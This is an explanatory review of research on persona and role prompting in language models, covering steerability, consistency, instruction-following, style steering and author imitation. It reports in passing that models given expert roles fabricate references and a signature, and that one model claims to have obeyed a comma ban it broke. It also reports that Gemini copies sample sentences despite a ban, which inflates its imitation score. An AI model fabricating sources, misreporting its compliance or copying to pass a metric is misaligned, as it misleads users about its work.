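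Gains from each of the seven pairs can be reused for the other six, which makes 42 combinations. In 40 of them, reuse with one adjustment predicted worse than shared scaling, which ignores the other model's pattern and estimates one multiplier. The difference was significant in 29 of those 40, and reuse was never significantly better. Even between Tülu and Llama 3.1, which developers fine-tuned from the same base model, reuse had no significant benefit in either direction.

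Flexible reuse removed the significant losses, but its median improvement over shared scaling was only 0.03 points. The second adjustment lets the method work entirely without the borrowed pattern, so the lack of a loss is not evidence that the pattern helped.

The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-3. Its own gains improved predictions by 3.1 points, while gains borrowed from other models, with one adjustment, worsened them by 1.8 points on average. In several of the other models, even refitting barely beat shared scaling, so a borrowed pattern could add little. Copying another model's measured effects without using a base model was usually even worse. After one overall adjustment, the copied effects accounted for a median of 47% of the new model's effects.

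### Rewording the prompt

The same comparison applies to two prompts given to one model. The reworded prompt described the persona in the third person and asked which option this respondent would select. Refitting did better than reuse with one adjustment in all six pairs tested.

Other changes often did no harm. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old gains still worked better than shared scaling in four of the six pairs. In a separate test with 16 psychological traits, gains learned for personas in one country remained useful for personas in four others, in all five models tested. All prompts were in English, and the test compared each model only with itself, so it doesn't show that the models portray any of the five countries correctly.

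Most users have one finished model and no base version to compare it with. The simplest approach for them is to assume that persona effects measured with the old prompt still apply after rewording. In Qwen3, the old effects accounted for only 28% of the new ones, but multiplying them all by the same number raised this to 81%, so the rewording mainly changed their overall strength. In OLMo-3, the old effects accounted for 70%, a multiplier added nothing, and refitting raised the figure to 75%, so the same rewording changed the pattern of the effects.

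This kind of change can be easy to miss in a correlation. When Zhou and colleagues changed both the wording and the examples, the old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 when they subtracted the average gain from each set. The original correlations were high mainly because nearly all the gains were positive and similar in size.

Suppose two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 with the old prompt, and 0.9 and 1.1 with the new one. The correlation, calculated without subtracting the average, is 0.98, even though the order of the gains has reversed. Reusing the old gains would give about four times the squared error of using a multiplier of 1 for both attributes.

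An attribute can also have much less effect in a longer description. When the researchers added an attribute to the full profile of an invented person, or replaced an existing attribute with it, its effect in base models was 2% to 10% of what it had been alone.

### Which wording to choose

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested which common wordings give the best results, using prompt types drawn from 47 earlier papers. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or present her traits as answers in an interview. It can also state the group in ordinary words, list it as on a form, or imply it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Pairing an option from each set gives nine prompt types, which the researchers tried on five open models and 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity.

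When prompts used names or the interview format, self-descriptions contained fewer words that set a group apart from white or male personas, and in most models they were more varied. These formats also mostly stopped models from answering the English prompts in another language. This happened in up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group.

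Fewer group-specific words may mean less stereotyping, but they would also result if a surname simply had less effect than an explicit label. The survey results leave this open. For OLMo-2 7B, the model closest to real survey answers, the average distance from those answers was 0.14 with most prompt types, including all those that used a name. It fell to 0.12 only when an interview stated the group explicitly. (Random answers would have scored 0.25.)

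Names can also suggest the wrong group. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one text included a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. On this evidence, the interview format is the safer of the two.

The format of the question can matter more than the wording of the persona. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with right answers, on subjects from mathematics to social norms. Each of 41 personas answered under 48 settings, which combined four persona wordings, four question formats and three temperatures. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token.)

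| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference between two settings | Questions right in all 48 settings, as a share of those right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 0.04% |

The last column is a strict test. If a model gets a question right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 38% chance of getting it right 48 times in a row. Still, the two larger Qwen models had almost the same accuracy across settings while the set of questions they got right changed, so stable average accuracy is poor evidence that a persona gives consistent answers.

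Question format caused the most instability and temperature usually the least. Formats that required an explanation were the least stable. The best and worst personas also differed between a stable setting and an unstable one, so a ranking from one setup may not hold in another. The type of persona made little difference to the instability, some of which would probably occur without any persona.

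### Why a more responsive model can fit people worse

Choosing a model by how strongly it responds to a persona requires a measure that accounts for models' different starting points. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024; conference version 2025), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues proposed an index that subtracts the starting point. The steerability score of Liu and colleagues records only whether a statement ends up on the requested side, including for incongruous personas.

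The prompt lists one or more principles that express a trait, such as keeping things organised. The model then says whether it would make various other statements about the same trait. Its yes and no answers give a profile, and the index for one direction is

index = [d(baseline, extreme) − d(steered, extreme)] / d(extreme, opposite extreme)

where d is the distance between two profiles, and the extreme is the profile of a model whose every answer goes in the requested direction. A value of 0 means no movement, and a negative value means that the model moved the wrong way.

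Miehling and colleagues tested six small models on 32 traits. With a single principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 when steered towards a trait and 0.56 when steered away from it. The other models also tended to score higher when steered away. The traits include both psychopathy and agreeableness, so steering away from a trait does not always mean worse behaviour. Adding more principles usually moved a model further, though Phi-3 Medium sometimes moved back.

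Some of this asymmetry may be arithmetic. Suppose a model's profile is a single number, the share of its answers that are agreeable, and that share starts at 0.8. It can rise by at most 0.2 but fall by as much as 0.8. Prompts that move it half the available distance in each direction would score 0.1 for increasing agreeableness and 0.4 for reducing it, even though the model is equally hard to steer both ways. Miehling and colleagues report that many baselines were skewed and that models were also harder to steer in some directions than others. The index combines the two effects, so a low score could mean either that the model is hard to steer towards the trait or that it already shows it.

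A high score doesn't prove that a model imitates people well, either. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of eight models with the answers of real Americans. In six of the eight comparisons, the version that responded more strongly to personas matched people's answers less closely. This was the fine-tuned version each time, and fine-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer.

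Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people would answer yes to a question. A model gives "yes" a probability of 99% for an older persona and 1% for a younger one. Its predictions depend very strongly on the persona, and it correctly predicts the majority answer in each group. A standard penalty for such predictions is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each person's actual answer. This model's penalty is 1.85, compared with 0.69 for a model that ignores the persona and always gives 50%.

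Lutz and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B gave a single answer a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases. It identified the majority view well, but random answers matched the spread of human answers better than its answers did.

Overconfidence is easy to correct if some human answers are available. Zhou and colleagues divided each model's log odds by one number fitted to survey data, which almost eliminated the disadvantage of choosing the more responsive version. About 32 questions with known human answers were enough.

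The correction cannot change which of two groups is more in favour, and the models were poor at predicting this. The researchers took 141 differences between groups that were clear in one half of the survey respondents. The other half showed a difference in the same direction 95% of the time, while the fine-tuned models did so 57% to 70% of the time. The base models did about as badly, so fine-tuning is not the main cause. The study also doesn't show whether responsiveness itself does any harm, because the more responsive version was always the fine-tuned one.

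Zhou and colleagues' results all come from small open models, and almost all from the probabilities of two fixed answers. Persona effects may carry over better or worse in larger commercial models. Because the method multiplies an existing effect, it also cannot represent one that fine-tuning creates from nothing. A forced choice between A and B is weak evidence of what a persona will write in an essay.

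### One persona in a survey, an essay and a chat

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* by Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) is the closest test of one persona across different kinds of writing. They gave five open models 44 short personas: one happy, one sad, six based on occupations, four on political positions and 32 on combinations of personality traits. With each persona, the models filled in questionnaires, wrote an 800-word personal story, listed 20 Facebook updates and answered eight everyday questions about topics like work, family and music. In a fifth task, a second model replied to each of those eight answers, and the first model then responded once more in persona.

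The questionnaires had their own scoring. For the other tasks, GPT-4o judged whether the writer seemed happy or sad, economically left or right, and so on for each trait. Its labels had a kappa of 0.68 with human labels on 100 examples. The researchers then measured how mixed the labels were for each persona:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. The score is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, a split of 96 to 4 gives 0.24 and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72. The table shows the average over all five tasks for the trait that the prompt assigned.

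| Model | Happiness | Occupation | Personality | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

A low score means that a persona is consistent, but not necessarily correct. For example, a sad persona that always sounded happy would score 0. Reusens and colleagues checked correctness separately and found that the models mostly expressed the trait they were given, but had trouble maintaining antagonistic or careless characters.

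Political personas had the highest scores in all five models, though only by a small margin in Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks partly explain this. Someone asked about their favourite music has little reason to mention taxes, and the scoring counts neutral text as inconsistent, so a real socialist would also score poorly on that question.

Questionnaires, essays and social media posts gave the most consistent results. On the everyday questions, with or without a follow-up, consistency did not differ significantly between traits the prompt assigned and traits it left open. The follow-up improved consistency slightly, probably because it gave the judge more text, but one extra reply cannot show whether a persona lasts through a long conversation. A persona's consistency in one kind of task was mostly a weak predictor of its consistency in another, so passing a questionnaire does not show that a persona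 will work in a chat, where many products use it.

The prompt also changed traits it didn't mention. In Qwen2.5 32B, the economist came across as introverted and the other five occupations as extroverted. Sad personas seemed less conscientious and less open to experience than happy ones, and right-wing personas seemed less agreeable than left-wing ones. When neither the prompt nor a stereotype supplied a trait, the models tended to sound happy, conscientious and agreeable, like the default assistant. If a developer changes that default, any trait the prompt leaves out could change too.

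### What to test again after a change

Users should remeasure every persona they rely on after changing the model, because results from a similar model or an earlier version are not a safe substitute. They should do the same after changing the wording or question format, even if the model stays the same. New examples or a new country for the persona call for a smaller check. A persona that moves from questionnaires to essays or chat needs a test on essays or chat.

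The most informative test is to ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the results attribute by attribute, because averages and raw correlations can both look stable even when attributes have swapped positions. Anyone who uses personas to stand in for real people also needs to compare the results with some human answers, including the direction of differences between groups.

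Refitting also needs enough questions to be worthwhile. In the prompt tests by Zhou and colleagues, refitting from eight questions per attribute did worse than keeping the old gains with one adjustment. Refitting became the better method at 16 to 32 questions per attribute in eleven of the twelve settings, and at 64 in the other.

A more cautious form of refitting, which moves away from a starting pattern only as far as the new data justify, did better than the old gains with a single adjustment applied, even with eight questions. Starting from the old gains had no detectable advantage over starting from one common multiplier, so little would be lost by discarding them. Asking 64 questions for each of the 57 attributes took about 36,700 prompts per pair of models, but a user who cares about one attribute with two values needs only 128 prompts for each version.

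## Asking the model to answer as a professional

Assigning a role to a model is very common. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, more than 90% of which gave the model a role or an identity. When the role is a profession, how reliably the model adopts it matters less than whether it improves the work.

In the most detailed test so far, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that giving a model a role often makes its answers deeper and more complete, but makes it much worse at following exact instructions.

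### The same task with and without a role

Ji and colleagues searched public logs of chatbot conversations for users who assigned a role and then asked for substantial work. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role, and discarded tasks that depended on the role. This left about 1,340 pairs for each of eight models.

Both versions included the same one to three formal rules, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked each answer using code from IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, and an answer passed only if it obeyed all the rules. Each conversation ran for up to five turns, usually the full five, with Qwen3.5-397B playing the user. Only the first turn allows a strict comparison of the two versions, because the simulated user's later questions depended on the earlier answers.

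Qwen3.5-397B also judged the qualities a program cannot check. For each task and quality, a model wrote three to seven yes/no questions from the version of the request without the role, so the same checklist applied to both answers. The score, from 1 to 5, is 1 + 4 × the share of questions passed. Expert depth covers things like priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Procedural fidelity means a plan, document or piece of code is complete and usable. Non-fabrication means the conversation supports every citation, statistic and name in the answer.

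In one example, the task was to write a brief emergency-department guideline for acute heart failure, with no commas and with the title in double angle brackets. Without a role, the model followed both rules but gave generic advice, such as monitoring renal function. When asked to answer as a cardiologist, it discussed hypoperfusion (too little blood reaching the organs), but it broke the rules and cited a fabricated reference.

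### What the eight models gained and lost

| Model | Rules obeyed, no role | Rules obeyed, with role | Expert depth (points) | Procedural fidelity (points) | Non-fabrication (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 |
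| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 |

The last three columns give the change in score divided by five, in points. Because the scale starts at 1, these points understate the change in the share of checklist questions passed. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gain of 19.8 points means that the share of questions on expert depth that its answers passed rose by about 25 percentage points.

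Every model followed the rules 17 to 30 percentage points less often when given a role, and this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Compliance fell most for rules that constrain wording throughout an answer, such as length limits, forbidden words and required keywords, and less for rules about outer structure, such as titles.

One user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) to find German mentions of a 13th-month salary, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When asked to answer as an analyst, it added an introduction, a note and examples, which contained four commas. In the note, the model said that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, so it had applied the rule to the pattern and ignored it in the rest of the answer.

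Ji and colleagues conclude that explaining things like a professional competes with following the rules. That fits the Qwen models, but Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop in rule-following and its answers gained almost no depth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 points on the rules while its answers became no deeper and slightly less complete. Adjusting for answer length hardly changed the effect. With a role, all eight models scored between 52% and 60% on the rules, down from between 75% and 89%. Competition from expert detail is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the study does not isolate what else in the role prompts might matter.

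### How much the role makes models fabricate

The paper's abstract lists unsupported detail among the drawbacks of giving the model a role, but the non-fabrication scores barely changed. The change was not statistically significant in two of the Qwen models, and GPT-5.4's score improved slightly.

Part of the reason is that failures were rare. Average scores without a role were already between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Even with a role, only 7.3% of the largest Qwen model's responses failed, most often because of unsupported statistics or named institutions. The difference was clearer when a judge compared both answers side by side. In the six models tested this way, the judge preferred the answer with the role on non-fabrication only 22% to 36% of the time. This kind of comparison can pick up one extra dubious figure that a pass/fail checklist misses.

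Answer length explains most of the rest. In the Qwen models, adjusting for length reduced the average fall from 0.06 to 0.009 points on the five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. A role therefore seems to add unsupported details, which readers still have to check, mainly by making answers longer and more specific.

The non-fabrication score has its own limits. Nobody looked up the facts, so an answer loses points for a true statistic if it gives no source. A refusal gets full marks. In one case, the model without a role refused to write a patient case study that referred to photos. As a "medical researcher", it wrote the whole study and later added a journal reference and a department chief's signature, with nothing to support either. With the role, its non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6, and its expert depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0.

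### Does the judge reward the look of expertise?

An answer can meet a checklist item for discussing trade-offs and still get the trade-offs wrong. Three people checked the judge's work on 100 pairs and agreed with it well on expert depth (kappa 0.76 to 0.78). But they used the same checklists, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the questions much as people would, not that the questions measure expertise.

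Changing the judge gives a more informative test. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B.

| Judge | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Domain correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.15 |

All four judges found the answers with a role more complete, but they disagreed about whether these answers were more correct. Even the original judge found a much smaller gain in depth on these pairs than on the full set (0.35 against 0.96), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

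Length also inflates the gains. Across the Qwen models, adjusting for length reduced the gain in depth from 0.97 to 0.36 and the gain in procedural fidelity from 0.69 to 0.21. The judge also had instructions to ignore formal rules, so an answer that exceeded its word limit had more room to show depth and no penalty on its depth score.

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models roles such as emergency physician or emergency nurse. A panel of three LLM judges tended to prefer the medical roles in safety-critical cases. The researchers then selected cases in which all three judges had agreed on the best persona, and showed pairs of answers to three clinicians without revealing the roles. The clinicians agreed moderately about safety (kappa 0.43), but reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about reasoning quality. This doesn't prove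 that the LLM judges were wrong, but it is a good reason to distrust small gains in "expertise" measured only by LLM judges.

### Questions with a right answer

Abdullahi and colleagues also had the models sort patients into self-care, routine care and emergency care, and compared the results with reference labels. The emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and lowered it by about 10 points on routine cases. The role probably makes the model more likely to send people to hospital, which is right more often for the emergency patients. If so, the role changed the model's default guess without adding medical knowledge.

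Expert personas often make models less accurate on general knowledge questions. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They suggest that a persona strengthens instruction-following at the expense of factual recall.

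One of their results suggests a simpler cause. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The persona used for those questions was a long description of a helpful assistant, so asking for expertise cannot have caused the drop. The researchers compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token instead of having the models write answers, and a prompt can distort those probabilities without removing any knowledge. The models were also small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the drop may be much smaller in a large model that reasons in writing before it answers.

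On open-ended tasks, Hu and colleagues found that long expert personas raised a judge's ten-point scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. They also report that personas improve formatting, which seems to contradict the results on formal rules. Both results can hold because a role leads the model to use the usual format of a professional's work, which helps if the user has left the format open but gets in the way if the user has specified another. With a writer persona, for example, a model asked for a professional email added a subject line and numbered questions, and the judge's score rose from 7 to 9.

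Their method, PRISM, is meant to keep the gains from personas without the losses. A model writes practice questions, answers each one with and without a persona, and compares the two answers in both orders. The persona's answer counts as better only if it wins both comparisons. The winning answers are used to train a small add-on to the model, and a gate is trained to turn it on only for suitable questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gate turned on the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety questions. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average across all tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 for ordinary expert prompts.

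*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) had earlier compared 162 personas on seven older models. It included 30 variants of "helpful assistant" to measure how much the wording alone affects the results. Across all of MMLU, using no persona ranked first out of 193 options. Expert personas did better in their own fields than those from other fields, and a few ranked first on narrow subjects. On psychology, the psychologist persona ranked first and using no persona ranked third, but the psychologist ranked only 56th overall.

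In law, the better of two legal personas ranked first, and the prompt without a persona ranked second. In health, the prompt without a persona ranked first, and the best of eleven healthcare personas ranked fourth. Even these results overstate how well expert personas work, because a user would have to know in advance which of several similar titles works best. A role can also lower a model's performance to match the character's. On MMLU, average accuracy rose with each level of the persona's schooling, from primary school to graduate education.

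### Advice and explanation

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open questions. For each question, another model chose the most suitable of 38 expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Measure | No role | Chosen expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
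| Average of six measures, all questions | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| Average, requests for advice | 4.38 | 4.40 |
| Average, requests for an explanation | 4.44 | 4.32 |

The overall averages are nearly equal because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity almost cancel out. Roles did best in medicine and psychology, where many people want cautious guidance. They did worse on questions such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, where extra terminology and caveats make the answer harder to follow. The advantage for advice is tiny, and the researchers warn that the judge may favour professional wording. The loss of clarity is larger and appeared in all six subject areas.

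### Training that rewards only correct answers

The training method also influences how much a persona affects accuracy. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model only when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. The paper measures stability as the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best, so a value of 1 means that the persona makes no difference.

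Their idealised account treats each answer as a writing style plus a chain of reasoning. Training multiplies the probability of a style by

1 + (k − 1)μ

where μ is the chance that this style led to a correct answer before training, and k is a number above 1 that grows with the strength of the training. Suppose k is 9, and a model told to answer as a small child is equally likely to write like a child, with a 10% chance of being right, or like a textbook, with a 50% chance. The multipliers are 1.8 and 5, so the share of childlike answers falls from 50% to 26%.

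Accuracy within each style rises to kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ), which is 50% for the childlike style and 90% for the textbook style. The ratio of childlike to textbook accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.56. The training therefore makes accuracy vary less between styles, but it also makes the child persona harder to recognise.

The training method PerMix-RLVR puts a randomly chosen persona in front of each problem but still rewards only the answer. Using this method, Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, then tested it on harder problems with personas not used in training. They measured persona expression with a separate role-play test.

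| Training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.82 | 3.41 |

Ordinary RLVR weakened role-play only slightly, so the evidence for a trade-off is modest. On easy programming problems, it even lowered stability from 0.74 to 0.72, while PerMix-RLVR raised stability to 0.77. PerMix-RLVR's improvement in role-play is harder to explain, since nothing in the training rewards staying in character. If the improvement holds in larger models, developers could reduce the accuracy a model loses when given a role without making it worse at playing that role.

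### When a role prompt is worth its cost

A role is worth trying for advice or a professional document if the user has left the format open and can check the names, figures and references. It is a poor choice for factual questions and plain explanations. It is even worse when other software has to read the output, because a model that breaks a format rule in four answers out of ten will cause repeated failures. The role should match the cases as well as the profession. For example, an emergency physician is the wrong persona for a general practice whose patients mostly have coughs and sprains.

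The benefit also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B followed far fewer rules when given a role, and their answers gained almost no depth. More technical ways of assigning the role add little. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that activation steering alone at best matched a plain role prompt, and that combining the two raised the share of answers in which the role came through by 5 to 8 percentage points.

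For a task that needs both depth and an exact format, a sensible precaution is to draft with the role and then have the model reformat the draft in a separate request without the role. Asking directly for trade-offs, unusual cases and priorities might produce as much depth with fewer drawbacks, but Ji and colleagues did not test this, since their only comparison was between using a role and not using one.

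## Writing in a requested style or in one person's style

Giving a model a profession changes its writing style as well as its advice. Many requests concern only style, as when a user wants a letter to be less formal or an email to sound like their own writing. Some users describe the qualities the text should have, and others supply samples of one person's writing.

### Changing one quality without changing others

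*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) treats a text as a point in a four-dimensional space: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas produce the scores, so the results do not depend on an LLM's judgment. The formula for reading difficulty uses word and sentence length, and the one for formality uses the mix of parts of speech. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 over the normal range of the source texts, which were news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses.

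A request such as "make this harder to read and slightly longer" then corresponds to a target point, and three measures describe how the output misses it:

steering error = distance from the output to the target

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance the text moved

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.4 harder and 0.3 more formal. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, because the model overshot by a third. The text moved 0.5 overall and 0.3 in formality, which the user didn't ask to change, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

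Each model received 2,048 requests to change three of the four qualities. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so the typical text changed in a direction about 46 degrees away from the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version, but they had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because the prompts expressed amounts only with words like "slightly" and "much".

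When asked to make a text harder to read, models also made it more formal. A text can score as both difficult and informal on the two formulas, but such texts are less common. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 when asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to change them in opposite directions. Models had similar trouble with incongruous personas.

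Chang and colleagues tried adding specific instructions, asking for an explanation of the edits and telling the model to change nothing else, but these prompts did little to reduce the side effects. Generating several answers and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a steering error of 0.404, lower than any model in the study reached with one attempt. The model can therefore produce good answers but rarely does, and each further doubling of the attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

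They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality alone. The average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The orthogonality comparison slightly favors the untrained model, which returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases and so caused no side effects in them.

After training, side effects, measured as orthogonality, were about equally large whether a request changed the two qualities in the same direction or in opposite ones. Chang and colleagues count this as progress, but the gap closed mainly because orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests in the same direction. For requests in opposite directions, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

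### Measuring the distance between a text and an author

Four scores are not enough to identify a writer, and a written description is not much better. When Cisar and colleagues generated texts from descriptions, the texts hardly grouped by persona. Researchers who want one person's style therefore usually give the model samples of that person's writing.

Researchers judge the generated text with methods from authorship verification, which tests whether the same person wrote two texts. A common tool is LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts to produce embeddings in which texts by the same author lie close together. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

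*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) provides reference points for interpreting LUAR distances, based on the Amazon reviews of 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair. Given a random pair of each kind, LUAR places the same-author pair closer together 96% of the time.

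### Six models and a hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles and took the six most typical reviews by each. Each of six models received three reviews by one reviewer at a time, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new review in a product category the samples did not cover. One prompt asked only for the same style, while a longer one drew attention to features such as rhythm and tone and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With two sets of samples and two prompts per reviewer, each model wrote 400 reviews, 2,400 in total. A review passed if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

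| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, longer prompt | Reviews that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% |

Gemini's overall average distance was 0.300, between the values for the same author and for different authors. Claude's reviews were about as far from the samples as a different person's would be, and those of the other four models were further away. If the distances follow a bell curve, the published averages and spread imply that roughly 7% of pairs by two different people would also fall below the threshold, and five of the six models did so less often than that.

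These were also easy cases, because the chosen people's reviews were unusually consistent and so gave the models clear examples to follow. Each person's six reviews were 0.131 apart on average, compared with 0.197 for reviewers in general. Even within this group, the models generally came closer to the more consistent writers. The correlation between the spread of an author's samples and the distance of the imitation was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. Whether an author's style was unusual made no reliable difference to how close the imitation came.

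### Copying mistaken for imitation

Gemini's lead looks much less impressive given how much it copied. Under the simple prompt, 743 sentences in its reviews were identical to sentences in the samples. For comparison, Gupta and Ishihara matched three of each person's own reviews against the other three and found 58 repeated sentences. The human count covers more text, so these totals understate the difference. Gemini copied about 3.7 sentences per review, while the reviewers repeated about 0.2.

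A shared topic cannot explain the gap, because no reviewer wrote about the same product category twice. The human baseline therefore spans different topics, as the models' task does. Most of the sentences people repeated would suit any product.

Gemini also adapted sentences. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The longer prompt banned copying, but the ban had little effect, with 690 identical sentences. More of Gemini's reviews passed under that prompt (36%) than under the simple one (29%).

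The evidence that copying caused the passes is indirect, since the study does not report how many of the passing reviews contained copied sentences. But Gemini's imitations tended to be closer to an author when they shared more words with the samples (a correlation of −0.41 with distance), while those more similar in meaning were not significantly closer (−0.12). In the other five models, imitations that shared more words with the samples were not significantly closer.

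A distance score alone is therefore a poor test of imitation, because a model can improve its score by copying from the samples. The 32.5% is better read as a result of both imitation and copying, in a group of authors chosen for their consistency.

The other models repeated too few sentences. They had between 1 and 47 identical sentences per prompt, fewer than each person's own texts had in common. Writers reuse favorite phrases, so a model that avoids all repetition leaves out part of their style. When the longer prompt cut Grok's identical sentences from 38 to 2, its average distance rose from 0.447 to 0.532. But GPT-5.2 Pro's average distance fell slightly after a similar cut, so avoiding repetition is at most part of the explanation.

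Each model also kept its own writing habits. A classifier that counted only words and word pairs was right 87% of the time about which of the six models, or the human group, had written a review. "Great" was a strong marker of human reviews, and "Compared" was a strong marker of Grok's. Gemini's reviews were the hardest to identify, and the classifier most often mistook them for human ones, as it would if Gemini had copied human sentences.

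Gupta and Ishihara ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, so the scores do not cover the best models of late 2026. Their check for copying is worth repeating on any newer model that seems to do well.

### News and email against forums and blogs

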